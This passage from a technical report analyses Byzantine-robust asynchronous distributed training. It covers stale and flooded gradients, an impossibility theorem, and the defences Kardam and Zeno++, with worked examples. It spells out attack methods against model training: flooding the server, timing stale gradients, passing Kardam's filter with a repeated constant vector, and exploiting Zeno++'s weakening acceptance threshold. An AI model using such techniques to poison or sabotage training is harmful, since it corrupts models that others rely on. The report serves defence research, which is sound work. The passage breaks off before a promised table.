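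SparseFed's protection reduces accuracy somewhat. Panda and colleagues report a loss of no more than 1%, but their own comparison without attackers shows a larger one. Accuracy was 90.0% with no defence, 88.0% with clipping, 87.0% with SparseFed at k = 50,000 and 79.8% at k = 1,000, the value they recommend for that network. SparseFed with exact top-k also doesn't reduce uploads, because every device still sends its full update. To reduce them, Panda and colleagues have devices send compact random summaries of their updates, from which the server can approximately recover the largest entries of the total update.

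## Why late updates break the majority argument

Local steps and compression change what workers send, but training still runs in rounds, and each participating worker sends one message per round. An honest majority of participating workers therefore guarantees the honest majority of messages that robust aggregators rely on.

*Asynchronous* training has no rounds. The server starts by sending the model to all workers. Whenever a gradient arrives, the server subtracts η times that gradient from the model and sends the new model only to the worker that sent the gradient, which then starts its next one. The other workers continue computing gradients at older models. The time this saves depends on how much the workers' speeds differ. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that synchronous training with 100 workers of unequal speed took twice as long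 when the standard deviation of the speeds was 12 times as large.

Asynchrony causes two separate problems. Honest gradients can be out of date when they arrive, and a few workers can send most of the gradients.

### How wrong an honest late gradient can be

Suppose a worker's gradient arrives with delay τ, so the server has updated the model τ times since the worker fetched it. Smoothness limits the error of the late gradient to L times the distance the model has moved. If no gradient is longer than G, each update moves the model by at most ηG, and therefore

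error of the late gradient ≤ L × τ × η × G.

With L = 1, η = 0.1, τ = 10 and G = 1, the error can be as large as 1, the full length of a gradient.

The loss ½x² reaches this limit. Its gradient at x is x, so L = 1. Suppose 16 workers fetch the model at x = 1 and each computes the gradient 1. The server applies the reports one at a time, and each moves the model by 0.1.

| Updates before the report arrives | Model x | True gradient | Gradient the worker sends | Error |
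|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

After ten updates the model is at the minimum, but the eleventh report moves it away. The sixteenth worker is also honest, but it reports the true gradient reversed and doubled, as an attacker using inner-product manipulation might. *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) illustrates the same difficulty with a drawing in which a stale honest gradient is as far from the true one as a poisoned gradient might be.

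An attacker can also compute a correct gradient and deliberately hold it back until it points the wrong way. Cox and colleagues assume that attackers know when every other worker will report, and can time their own reports to arrive just before or after. The server can't reject a delayed gradient as false, because it is correct for the model the worker fetched. But the server can track which model it sent to each worker, so it can measure the delay and give old gradients less weight.

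### Delay without attackers

When all workers are honest, delay is manageable. Koloskova and Stich (2022) report in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* that earlier analyses needed on the order of σ²/ε² + τₘₐₓ/ε updates to bring the squared gradient norm down to ε. Here τₘₐₓ is the longest delay, so one very slow machine was enough to ruin the guarantee. They replaced τₘₐₓ with the average delay by adapting the step size to each gradient's delay.

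The delays of the gradients that arrive average at most n − 1. This is because each update adds one to the delay of every gradient still in progress, and at most n − 1 other workers have one in progress. If one of 25 workers reports only once every thousand updates, the longest delay is about 1,000, but the average is at most 24.

*Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) likewise proves guarantees that depend on the number of workers, n, and not on the delays. The proof compares the real model with an imaginary one that receives each gradient as soon as a worker starts computing it. The real model lacks only the gradients still in progress, so the two are never more than n − 1 gradients apart.

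Otsuka and colleagues point out that this argument fails when some workers are Byzantine. The imaginary model also receives the false updates, which can make up almost all the updates it gets, so staying close to it guarantees nothing.

### A few workers can send most of the updates

Suppose 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine and each reports ρ times as often as an honest worker. Their arrival share is

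5ρ/(5ρ + 20) = ρ/(ρ + 4).

If 20% of workers are Byzantine and each sends updates ρ times as often as an honest worker, they send 20% of all updates at ρ = 1, 50% at ρ = 4 and 71% at ρ = 10. A single Byzantine worker among 25 sends half of all updates at ρ = 24.

Such speeds are easy to reach because an attacker doesn't have to compute anything before replying. A software bug can have the same effect if it makes a worker keep returning an old stored result instead of computing a new one, so that it reports far more often than the others. Otsuka and colleagues call the deliberate version a flooding attack. In their tests, 5 Byzantine workers among 25 sent between a third and 94% of all updates.

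Flooding also increases the delay of honest gradients. If the server accepts 1,000 false updates while an honest worker computes one gradient, that gradient arrives with a delay τ of at least 1,000. Weighting gradients by 1/(1 + τ), a common way of handling delay, can then make flooding worse, because the server reduces the honest gradient to less than a thousandth of its size and applies the attackers' fresh updates in full.

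In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as it arrives, so there is no average for the robust aggregators of the earlier sections to replace. Their guarantee requires fewer than half of the messages to be Byzantine. With a single message, this means the sender must be honest, which is what the server is trying to determine. Cox and colleagues also point out that a single update gives the server little basis for accepting or rejecting it. Grouping the last 25 updates isn't enough either, because workers computed them from different versions of the model and an attacker flooding the server may have sent all 25.

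### The impossibility theorem

Damaskinos and colleagues introduced Kardam, which they describe as the first asynchronous training method that copes with Byzantine workers. They also proved a limit on all such methods. They call a method Byzantine-resilient if the gradient at the server's model converges to zero with probability one, despite up to b Byzantine workers. Their theorem rules this out under three premises:

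- *Delays are unbounded.* An honest gradient may arrive after any number of updates.
- *Successive acceptances are unbounded.* The server may accept any number of gradients in a row from one worker.
- *At least one worker is Byzantine.*

With unbounded delays, a Byzantine worker can send gradients faster than every honest worker for any length of time. The server may then accept one gradient after another from this worker before any honest gradient arrives, so the attacker chooses every step and can keep the model from ever converging.

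Damaskinos and colleagues mention a second proof. A method that contradicted the theorem could be used to build a protocol for reaching consensus among machines with unlimited message delays, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved impossible in 1985. They don't work out this construction, so the theorem rests on the direct argument.

The direct argument also assumes that the server can't tell a harmful gradient from a useful one. The theorem omits this premise and is worded to cover every distributed method, which is too broad. A server with trusted data could accept a gradient only if it nearly matches the gradient on those data. It could then accept a thousand gradients in a row from a Byzantine worker without harm, because each would be useful. Zeno++ avoids the theorem's conclusion by checking each update against trusted data.

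Dropping any of the three stated premises also opens a way out.

Suppose every honest gradient arrives with a delay of at most 100. In any 101 consecutive updates, the server receives at least one from each of the 20 honest workers, but the 5 attackers may have sent the other 81. If the server keeps only the latest message from each worker, 20 of the 25 messages are honest. The bound on delay therefore restores the honest majority only if the server also counts each worker once.

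Delay is measured in model updates, which attackers can produce. Otsuka and colleagues object that assuming a known maximum delay avoids the main problem, since attackers can make the delay as large as they want by flooding the server with updates. A bound in seconds, by contrast, depends only on the honest machines and the network. If every honest worker replies within a minute, the server can wait a minute and treat silent workers as faulty, but that is synchronous training with a time limit.

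The server can refuse a long series of gradients from the same worker. Limiting each worker separately fails against two attackers, who can take turns and shut out all honest workers. Kardam therefore limits groups of b workers, so that any 2b + 1 gradients accepted in a row include at least b + 1 honest ones. As a result, fast honest workers must sometimes wait for slower ones.

If no workers are Byzantine, the problem reduces to ordinary asynchronous training, which the results on delay cover. An organization that owns all the machines might accept this assumption, although a single faulty machine would violate it.

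### Bounding the share of updates

Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, replace the usual bound on Byzantine workers with a bound on Byzantine updates. In synchronous training every worker has the same influence, so counting workers makes sense. In asynchronous training a fast worker has more influence than a slow one, so they argue that counting updates is more natural. They assume that, at every point in training, Byzantine workers have contributed at most a fixed share λ < ½ of the updates so far.

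This assumption is strict at the start of training. The number of Byzantine updates can be at most λ after one update and 2λ after two. Both bounds are less than one, so the first two updates must be honest. An attacker that replies immediately violates the assumption.

Later in training, the assumption allows long attacks. With λ = 0.4, attackers that have stayed silent for 1,000 updates can send 666 in a row without exceeding their share. A separate assumption in the paper limits such bursts by requiring each worker's delay to stay within a fixed factor of its smallest delay. A burst of 666 updates raises the delay of every honest gradient in progress to at least 666. With 25 equally fast workers, the usual delay is about 24, so the factor would have to be about 28 to allow it.

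Attackers choose how often they send updates, so any limit on their share depends on their behaviour unless the server enforces it. For example, the server could measure how often each worker reports and accept updates from each one no faster than the median rate. Among 25 workers, at least 13 report at the median rate or faster. If 5 workers are Byzantine, at least 8 of those 13 are honest, so the attackers' share of accepted updates is at most 5/13, or 38%, however fast they send.

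This limit slows the faster half of the honest workers to the median speed, and it doesn't always keep attackers in the minority. With 7 attackers among 25 workers, their share could reach 7/13. THROTTLE enforces a limit more gradually, by giving repeated updates from the same worker less and less weight.

Any limit per worker also requires the server to know who sent each message. Otherwise an attacker could register many false workers or send messages in other workers' names. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) rules out both by assuming that honest machines can verify the source of a message.

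### Waiting for the first n − b replies

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use "asynchronous" in a different sense. Messages may take any amount of time, but training still runs in rounds. In each round, a machine waits for a certain number of messages and then continues without the rest. Their setting has no central server, but a server can follow the same rule.

A server can safely wait for at most n − b replies, because the b Byzantine workers may never reply. With 25 workers and 5 attackers, it waits for 20. The five missing workers may all be honest but slow, so all five attackers may be among the 20. The Byzantine share can therefore rise from 5/25 to 5/20.

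Attackers stay in the minority only if b < (n − b)/2, which means n > 3b. With 25 workers, the limit falls from 12 attackers to 8. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no method can succeed in this setting when n ≤ 3b, whereas 2b + 1 workers are enough if all messages arrive on time.

Leaving out honest workers also raises the unavoidable error. Suppose 10 honest workers send 0, the other 10 send 1, and 5 of the ones arrive late. The 5 attackers send 0, so the server receives 15 zeros and 5 ones. It must return 0, as in the example that limited κ, because all 5 ones could be Byzantine. The average over all 20 honest workers is 0.5. If the server receives all 25 messages, the same argument requires 15 honest zeros and 5 honest ones, whose average is 0.25.

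El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this doubling holds in general for n − b replies and also applies to training, so the remaining squared gradient norm is four times as high in the worst case. They tested two algorithms for this setting with one Byzantine machine. The faster one was at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging when the machines had similar data and almost three times slower when the data differed. Its proof requires n ≥ 6b + 1. The other needs only n ≥ 3b + 1 but was more than ten times slower.

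Waiting for fewer replies saves time but can give attackers a majority of those replies. The table shows the worst case for 5 attackers among 25 workers.

| Replies the server waits for | Largest possible Byzantine share | Smallest κ any rule can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 15 | 33% | 1 |
| 11 | 45% | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | No guarantee |
| 1 | 100% | No guarantee |

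The last row is fully asynchronous training. *dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, 2024) tested a server that waited for fewer gradients than the safe number. The simulation had 25 workers, 35% of them Byzantine, and the Byzantine workers replied faster than the others. The server initially needed only 8 gradients per step, so all of the first 8 could be false.

dSTAR therefore depends on a filter that compares each gradient with one the server computes on its own data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it reached about 89% accuracy under both ALIE and Empire, while the trimmed mean fell to 17% and 32%. The average time between steps fell from 7.6 to 3.8 seconds. The rival methods had no trusted data, so the accuracy results mostly show the value of the filter.

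Cox and colleagues propose waiting for 2b + 1 updates computed at the latest model, so that at least b + 1 are honest. Their method, Catalyst, groups the updates by direction and keeps the largest group. When a late update arrives, the server includes it in the next step if it fits with the 2b + 1 earlier ones, so slow workers' computation is not wasted.

The claim that 2b + 1 workers are enough to tolerate b Byzantine ones holds only if the attackers reply. With 25 workers and b = 9, the server waits for 19 updates. If the attackers send nothing, only 16 arrive and training stops. To prevent this, Catalyst needs n ≥ 3b + 1 workers, the same limit El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved.

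## Kardam: judging a late gradient by its rate of change

Kardam accepts or rejects each gradient as it arrives, whereas Catalyst and dSTAR make the server wait for a group of them. Damaskinos and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who resisted the Byzantine Empire. The Krum aggregation rule is named after his successor.

When a gradient arrives alone, the server has no others from the same round to compare it with, but it can compare it with the last gradient it accepted. If the loss is smooth, a large change in the gradient after a small change in the model is suspicious. The loss's second derivatives would predict the change more precisely, but a model with d parameters has d² of them. Kardam reduces the comparison to a single number, so the check takes little more computation than applying the gradient.

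Each gradient passes through three steps:

1. The *Lipschitz filter* rejects it if it changed too fast.
2. The *frequency filter* rejects it if its sender has supplied too many recent updates.
3. *Dampening* shrinks it according to its delay, and the server applies it.

The server then sends the new model to all workers. A rejected gradient leaves the model unchanged.

### The Lipschitz filter

The filter takes its name from the smoothness constant L, also called the gradient's Lipschitz constant. The server doesn't know L, so it relies on estimates from the workers. Each worker divides the distance between its last two gradients by the distance between the models at which it computed them, and reports the result. The server uses the (n − b)th smallest of these n estimates as its threshold. With ten workers and b = 2, that is the eighth smallest.

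When a gradient g arrives, the server computes a coefficient of its own,

‖g − last accepted gradient‖ / ‖current model − previous model‖,

and accepts g only if the result is no larger than the threshold.

Attackers can lie about their coefficients, but the threshold always lies between the coefficients of two honest workers. If both attackers report enormous numbers, the threshold, which is the eighth smallest coefficient, is the largest honest one. If both report zero, it is the sixth smallest of the eight honest ones.

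The example again uses the loss ½x², where the gradient equals x and L is 1. The server has just accepted the gradient 1.00 and, with a step size of 0.1, moved the model from 1.00 to 0.90. A little sampling noise scatters the reported coefficients, and the eighth smallest is 1.4.

| Arriving gradient | Sender | Change from 1.00 | Coefficient | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Honest worker with the current model | 0.10 | 1.0 | Accept |
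| −9.00 | Attacker sending −10 times the true gradient | 10.00 | 100 | Reject |
| 1.23 | Honest worker, three updates late | 0.23 | 2.3 | Reject |

The filter accepts anything between 0.86 and 1.14, which is the last accepted gradient plus or minus the threshold times the model's last move. An attacker can send any value in that range. The filter can also reject an honest gradient merely for being later than the one before it, as in the last row.

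### The frequency filter

The server keeps a list of the workers that supplied the last 2b accepted gradients. When a new gradient arrives, the server adds its sender to the list and rejects the gradient if any b workers together account for more than b of the 2b + 1 entries.

Under this rule, any 2b + 1 consecutive accepted gradients must all come from different workers. Suppose b = 2 and one worker supplied two of the last five gradients. That worker and any other on the list would together have supplied at least three, which is more than the two allowed. Damaskinos and colleagues note that the filter can force workers into a randomly shuffled rotation, and leave open whether it is too harsh for asynchronous training.

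In return, the server gets protection against flooding. Two attackers can supply at most two of every five accepted gradients, however fast they send. Flooding also can't make honest gradients look very late, because rejected gradients don't count as updates.

The attackers may instead send nothing, as they can with Catalyst. Filling the list then takes 2b + 1 honest workers, so Kardam also needs n ≥ 3b + 1. With ten workers and b = 3, all seven honest workers have to take turns, and the slowest of them limits the speed of training, as it does in synchronous training.

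### Dampening

The server multiplies each accepted gradient by a weight that equals 1 for a fresh gradient and falls as the delay τ grows. Damaskinos and colleagues prefer an exponential weight such as e^(−0.2τ) to the common 1/(1 + τ). At a delay of 5, the exponential weight is 0.37 and the common one is 0.17. The two are nearly equal at a delay of 13, and beyond that the exponential weight falls much faster.

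In the paper's theorem on convergence speed, the step size is divided by the average weight of the gradients in the same update. This makes up for the progress lost to dampening, but it also partly undoes the dampening. If the server applies gradients one at a time, the average is each gradient's own weight, so the division cancels the dampening completely. With this step size, dampening has an effect only if the server combines several gradients per update, which Kardam also permits.

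### Three hard cases for the filters

Kardam can reject an honest worker's gradient in a steep region, where the gradient changes quickly. Suppose the loss in the example curves ten times as sharply once x falls below 1. The gradient then drops from 1.00 to 0 as the model moves from 1.00 to 0.90, the minimum. An honest worker with the current model sends 0, and the server rejects this gradient because its coefficient is 10. A late worker that still has the model at 1.00 sends 1.00. That gradient passes with a coefficient of 0 and pushes the model past the minimum. The threshold stays low until three workers have reported larger coefficients. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will reject fast workers that reach a steep region before the others, and slow workers that are still in one after the others have left.

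**An attacker that repeats a constant vector.** With the original loss, the model is at 0.90 and the last accepted gradient is 1.00. Two attackers each send 1.00. Neither gradient differs from the last accepted one, so both pass with a coefficient of 0, and the model moves to 0.80 and then to 0.70. The frequency filter now blocks both attackers, but the server also rejects honest gradients computed at the current model. An honest worker sends 0.70, a change of 0.30 after a move of 0.10, which gives a coefficient of 3. The model doesn't move, so every later gradient computed at 0.70 fails in the same way. Training continues only if some honest worker is still computing at an older model, such as 0.90.

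This stall follows from the rule as the paper defines it. Damaskinos and colleagues consider attackers that send gradients with tiny coefficients, but they count only the honest workers that a lower threshold excludes.

The constant vector also shows that a low rate of change is weak evidence that a message is right. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) applies the same test to models that untrusted servers send to workers. It points out that a server can pass the test with a carefully built model that is arbitrarily far from the correct ones, so its method, LiuBei, adds a second filter that limits the distance between successive models.

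The frequency filter counts names, so an attacker can defeat it by forging other workers' identities. If b = 2 and one attacker can send under five names, it can supply every accepted gradient by rotating through them. It also shuts out the honest workers whose names it uses, because their own gradients then look like repeats. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) makes this objection and adds that a synchronous server can partly remedy the problem by discarding all messages that carry the same name in one round. An asynchronous server can't do that, because workers legitimately send repeatedly. Digital signatures would stop one worker from posing as another, so the objection matters mainly where workers are anonymous or can register freely.

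### The theorem and its cone

The main theorem needs several assumptions besides known identities:

- The number of workers satisfies n > 3b + 1, so ten workers allow two attackers.
- Honest gradients are right on average and have bounded noise. All honest workers therefore estimate the same gradient, which excludes workers with different data.
- The loss is smooth, and the spread of the honest gradients doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the model's parameters.
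- Beyond some distance from the origin, the gradient never vanishes, and a step against it leads back toward the origin. A penalty on large parameter values can provide this.
- The step sizes shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

Under these conditions, Damaskinos and colleagues first show that the model stays within some distance D of the origin. They then show that, after a starting period, the accepted gradient lies on average inside a cone around the true gradient g. The angle α between the cone's axis and its edge satisfies, approximately,

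sin α = σ/‖g‖.

If the true gradient is ten times as long as the noise, the accepted gradient is on average at most 6° off. If it is twice as long, the limit is 30°, and an update still makes at least half of the ideal progress. When the gradient is only as long as the noise, the angle reaches 90° and the guarantee ends. The cone therefore guarantees progress only until the gradient is about as long as the noise. It doesn't guarantee that the gradient reaches zero, which is how the paper defines Byzantine resilience. Larger batches help by lowering σ.

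The theorem on convergence speed has an error floor of (σ + LD)² in this report's notation, which is a very weak guarantee. If the origin is a stationary point, smoothness alone bounds the squared gradient norm by (LD)², which is smaller than the floor. If the stationary point is elsewhere within distance D of the origin, the theorem improves on the smoothness bound by at most a factor of four.

The proof also has a gap, because its argument works for exact gradients but not for noisy, sampled ones. It assumes that two successive accepted gradients differ by at most L times the distance the model moved, on the grounds that the threshold never exceeds an honest worker's coefficient. But noise can make those coefficients far larger than L. If sampling noise alone changes a worker's gradient by a distance of 1 while the model moves by 0.01, the worker reports a coefficient of about 100 even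 when L is 1. As the step sizes shrink, the model moves less but the noise doesn't shrink, so the coefficients grow without limit.

### How many updates survive

Damaskinos and colleagues also bound the share of useful updates. When nobody attacks, the filter still excludes b workers, so the share is (n − b)/n. When b attackers report tiny coefficients, the lower threshold excludes b of the n − b honest workers, so the share is (n − 2b)/(n − b). For n = 10 and b = 2, the shares are 8/10 = 0.80 and 6/8 = 0.75.

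The 0.80 is a share of all arriving updates, while the 0.75 is a share of honest updates only. If all ten workers report equally often, the six useful ones send 60% of the arrivals. The bounds cover only the Lipschitz filter and leave out the stall described above.

Damaskinos and colleagues say in their abstract that the slowdown is less than b/n. But according to their theorem, b/n is the smallest loss, and the loss under attack is b/(n − b), which is 25% instead of 20% in this example.

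### The original experiments

In the main experiments, the researchers trained a small image network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, with ten workers and b = 3. The theorem doesn't cover this setting because it requires at least eleven workers when b = 3. Most runs had no attackers. The researchers simulated delays that averaged 12 updates, with a standard deviation of 4.

Without dampening, training diverged. The weight e^(−0.2τ) led to faster learning than 1/(1 + τ), while the steeper e^(−0.5τ) gave many updates almost no weight and slowed training. With much longer delays, 1/(1 + τ) did better than the exponential, whose weights became too small. Damaskinos and colleagues report similar results for the dampening functions on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters.

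Every worker was honest, but the filters still rejected 27.9% of the gradients when the weight was 1/(1 + τ) and 19.6% when it was e^(−0.2τ). Both losses are smaller than the theorem's predicted minimum of 30% for b = 3, which suggests that the share of workers below the threshold doesn't determine the share of gradients that pass.

In the one attack test, three of the ten workers sent −10 times their gradient, and Kardam rejected all of these gradients. This is the easy case in the table above, though the table used a coefficient of 100. Damaskinos and colleagues call their attack experiments mostly illustrative, arguing that nobody can test every attack and only a proof can establish resilience. They don't report how many honest gradients the filters rejected in the same test.

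### The dispute over honest gradients

Xie and colleagues measured that share by training a network on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, under the same attack and with random delays of up to 15 updates. Kardam again rejected all the Byzantine gradients, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones. The resulting model was worse than one the server trained alone on 2,500 images.

Their explanation isn't quite right. They say that Kardam assumes at least b + 1 honest gradients among any 2b + 1 that arrive in a row, and that their attackers could send long runs of false ones. But Kardam's frequency filter enforces this condition on *accepted* gradients and assumes nothing about the order of arrival. The tests did break a different assumption, because they had four or eight attackers among ten workers and the theorem allows only two. No value of b works against four attackers. With b = 2, they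 may supply four of every five accepted gradients. With b = 4, the server needs gradients from nine different workers in a row, but only six workers are honest.

But too many attackers can't be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues also ran Kardam with b = 2 and no attackers, and it still learned more slowly than Zeno++, especially with longer delays.

Another possible cause is the way the Lipschitz filter is defined. A worker divides the difference between two noisy gradients by the distance the model moved between computing them, which may span ten updates. The server divides an equally noisy difference by the distance the model moved in a single update. With a ten-update gap, if noise dominates and the model moves steadily in one direction, an honest gradient's coefficient is about ten times the threshold, and the server rejects it. The original experiment lost at most 28% of its gradients,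 so either noise mattered less there or the code computes the coefficients differently.

A test within the theorem's limits would be more informative, and two later studies come closer to one. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with three and with six Byzantine workers. When the attackers reversed their gradients, Kardam failed to converge at every value of b tested. With three attackers, its filters barely distinguished honest gradients from Byzantine ones, rejecting about the same share of each.

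In 2026, Otsuka and colleagues tested Kardam on MNIST with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, which satisfies n > 3b + 1. All workers drew from the same data, as the theorem requires, and the team adapted Kardam from its designers' public code. The attacks were random noise, reversed gradients, Empire, ALIE, and flooding with random or fixed vectors, the last of which is the constant-vector attack at high speed. The team's own method, THROTTLE, did better than the existing methods in almost all of these tests. The exception they name is Empire, where two methods that use momentum, neither of them Kardam, beat THROTTLE.

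All three studies come from researchers who were proposing a rival method and may therefore have tuned Kardam less carefully. Still, the studies used different networks, datasets and numbers of workers, and none found a setting in which Kardam was the best defence.

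## Zeno++: checking each update against trusted data

Kardam checks each gradient against the last one the server accepted, which an attacker may have sent. In Zeno++, the server computes its own reference gradient from time to time on trusted data. The server accepts a worker's gradient only if a step along it should lower the loss on the trusted data, or raise it only slightly.

Robust aggregators compare the workers' messages with one another, so they need an honest majority. Zeno++ doesn't, because the server applies the same test to every gradient, regardless of what else arrived. Eight attackers among ten workers can't get anything past the test that a single attacker couldn't. The server doesn't need to know who sent a gradient. Honest gradients may arrive with any delay, and the set of Byzantine workers may change at any time.

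### From a loss decrease to an inner product

The test comes from Zeno, a synchronous method that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2018. Zeno gives each gradient g a score:

score = f(x) − f(x − γg) − ρ‖g‖².

Here x is the current model, γ is the step size, and f is the loss on a random sample of the trusted data. The first two terms measure how much the loss would fall if the server applied g alone. The last term, weighted by ρ > 0, penalizes long gradients, because a short false gradient does little harm. In each round, Zeno discards the gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

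An asynchronous server receives one gradient at a time, so it cannot sort gradients by score. *Zeno+* instead accepts a gradient g if its score is at least a fixed threshold −γε, where ε ≥ 0 is a tolerance. This requires the server to evaluate the loss at a new model for every gradient that arrives. Xie and colleagues consider this too much computation and present Zeno+ only as a step towards *Zeno++*, which reduces the computation with two approximations.

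The first replaces the loss decrease with its value for a very short step, γ⟨v, g⟩. Here v is the gradient of f at x, and ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The second approximation reuses the same v for several updates. The algorithm has four steps:

1. A gradient arrives from any worker, and the server rescales it to the length of v.
2. The server checks whether γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε, and discards the gradient if not.
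3. If the gradient passes, the server moves the model by γ times g in the opposite direction.
4. After every k accepted updates, or whenever it is idle, the server draws a new sample of trusted data and recomputes v at the current model.

Because of the rescaling, every accepted update moves the model by exactly γ‖v‖, so an attacker gains nothing by sending enormous values.

In the main experiments, k was 10 and each sample held 128 examples, so the server computed gradients for 12.8 examples per accepted update, while a worker computed 128. The server's load grows with the number of workers, because it checks all of their updates. If it accepts every update, it computes as much as one worker when there are ten workers, and as much as 100 workers when there are 1,000. Xie and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of workers, which keeps the load constant but, with 1,000 workers, makes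 v up to 1,000 updates old. Like a late worker's gradient, v becomes less accurate with age, and ten updates with a step size of 0.1 can already make its error as large as v itself. Otsuka and colleagues object that relying on trusted data may undermine the efficiency that makes distributed training worthwhile.

### The test as a limit on the angle

After rescaling, g is as long as v, so ⟨v, g⟩ = ‖v‖² cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Dividing the test by γ‖v‖² gives

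cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖².

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For the image experiments, Xie and colleagues used ρ = 0.002, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖².

| Squared length of v | Smallest cosine accepted | Largest angle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 89° |
| 5 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | −0.08 | 95° |
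| 0.2 | −0.48 | 119° |
| 0.1 | −0.98 | 169° |
| Below 0.098 | No limit | Any |

As training converges and v gets shorter, the test weakens until the server accepts every update, including the exact reverse of the right gradient. This happens because the tolerance lets a single update raise the trusted loss by up to about γε = 0.01, and a very short step can't raise it by that much in any direction. One such update is harmless, but a flooding attacker can send thousands. With ε = 0, the threshold would stay at 0.02 throughout. How far the test weakens in practice depends on the model, since sampling noise keeps v from shrinking to zero.

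Even a constant threshold of 0.02 leaves an attacker some room, because the inner product ignores the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is ½‖x‖² with at least two parameters, ε is 0, and the server knows the gradient exactly, so v = x. An attacker sends a gradient with a cosine of 0.02, which is almost perpendicular to v. The inner product predicts a small fall in the loss, but a step of 0.1‖x‖ at that angle multiplies ‖x‖² by

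1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1² = 1.006,

so the loss rises by 0.6%. Zeno+ would reject this update, since it evaluates the loss after the step. The damage is still small compared with what honest workers achieve. A fresh honest gradient multiplies ‖x‖² by 0.81, which undoes about 35 such false updates. The attackers would need an arrival share above 97% to drive the model away from the minimum.

### The theorem and its condition on ρ

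The version of the paper published at the ICML conference in 2020 gives an error bound for nonconvex losses. An earlier draft has the same formula but describes it as convergence to a critical point, which is another name for a stationary point. The theorem assumes:

- Both the training loss F and the trusted loss are L-smooth, and γ is below 1 and below 1/L.
- The squared length of the true gradient and of the server's gradient never exceeds V₁.
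- The squared length of the server's gradient never falls below some V₂ > 0.
- The mean squared distance between the server's gradient and the true gradient at the same model is at most V₃.
- The gradient v is at most k updates old.
- The weight ρ is at least α√γ × V₁/V₂ for some constant α > 0.

After T accepted updates, the average squared gradient norm is then at most

(F₀ − F*)/(α√γ T) + (√γ/α) × O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε),

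where O(·) leaves out constant factors. For γ = 1/(LT), Xie and colleagues conclude that the whole bound shrinks like 1/(α√T).

The conclusion requires a fixed α, and the acceptance test rules that out. Xie and colleagues don't make this check, but it follows from their formulas. A perfectly aligned gradient has a cosine of 1, so it passes only if

ρ ≤ γ(1 + ε/‖v‖²).

The theorem requires ρ to be at least of order √γ, but the test requires it to be at most of order γ, which is much smaller when the step size γ is small. Take L = 1, α = 0.1, V₁ = V₂ = 1 and T = 10,000, so that γ = 0.0001. The theorem then requires ρ ≥ 0.001, but with ε = 0.1 a perfect gradient passes the test only if ρ ≤ 0.00011. At ρ = 0.001, the server would require a cosine of at least 9.9, so it would reject every gradient. The theorem still holds in this case, but it describes the result after 10,000 accepted updates,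 and the server never accepts any.

The other option is to let α shrink with the step size, so that good gradients can pass. Both conditions on ρ hold only if

α ≤ √γ × (V₂/V₁) × (1 + ε/‖v‖²).

The factor √γ/α in the second term of the bound is then at least (V₁/V₂)/(1 + ε/‖v‖²), which doesn't depend on γ. The second term becomes an error floor that smaller steps don't lower.

The constants in the proof show how high this floor is. The proof in the earlier draft includes a term V₁/2 that the O(·) notation hides, so the bracket is at least V₁/2 + V₃ + ε. Even when v is as short as the theorem allows, which makes the test most lenient, the floor is at least

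V₁ × (V₁/2 + V₃ + ε)/(V₂ + ε).

The theorem also assumes that F has a minimum. The true gradient is zero there, but the server's squared gradient norm is at least V₂, so V₃ can't be smaller than V₂. The fraction is therefore always greater than 1, and the floor is higher than V₁. But the theorem already assumes that the squared gradient norm never exceeds V₁, so whenever an honest gradient can pass the test, the bound adds nothing to the assumptions. A companion theorem, for losses whose squared gradient norm grows with how far the loss is above its minimum, has the same conflict over ρ.

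A simpler argument does give a guarantee when ε = 0. Write c for ρ/γ, the smallest cosine accepted, and e for the distance between v and the true gradient at the current model. Smoothness implies that an accepted update changes the loss by at most

−γ‖v‖² × (c − γL/2 − e/‖v‖).

The loss is therefore certain to fall if e is below (c − γL/2) × ‖v‖. With c = 0.5 and γL = 0.1, it falls whatever the workers send, even if the server's gradient is wrong by up to 45% of its length. With the experimental value c = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, even an exact v gives no guarantee unless L is below 0.4, because of the curvature effect described above. A larger c gives a stronger guarantee, but the server rejects more honest gradients.

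None of these arguments limits how long the server waits between accepted updates. In a later revision, Xie and colleagues state that T counts only gradients that pass the test, and that they have no theory of how many will. They add that the bound holds even if Byzantine messages prevent every honest gradient from arriving. In that case, attackers can stop training by sending only gradients that fail the test.

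### The CIFAR-10 and text experiments

In the CIFAR-10 tests where Kardam performed poorly, Xie and colleagues set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as trusted data and divided the rest randomly among the ten workers. They drew each delay at random between zero and a maximum, and the attackers again sent −10 times their gradient. The table shows how many honest gradients Zeno++ rejected.

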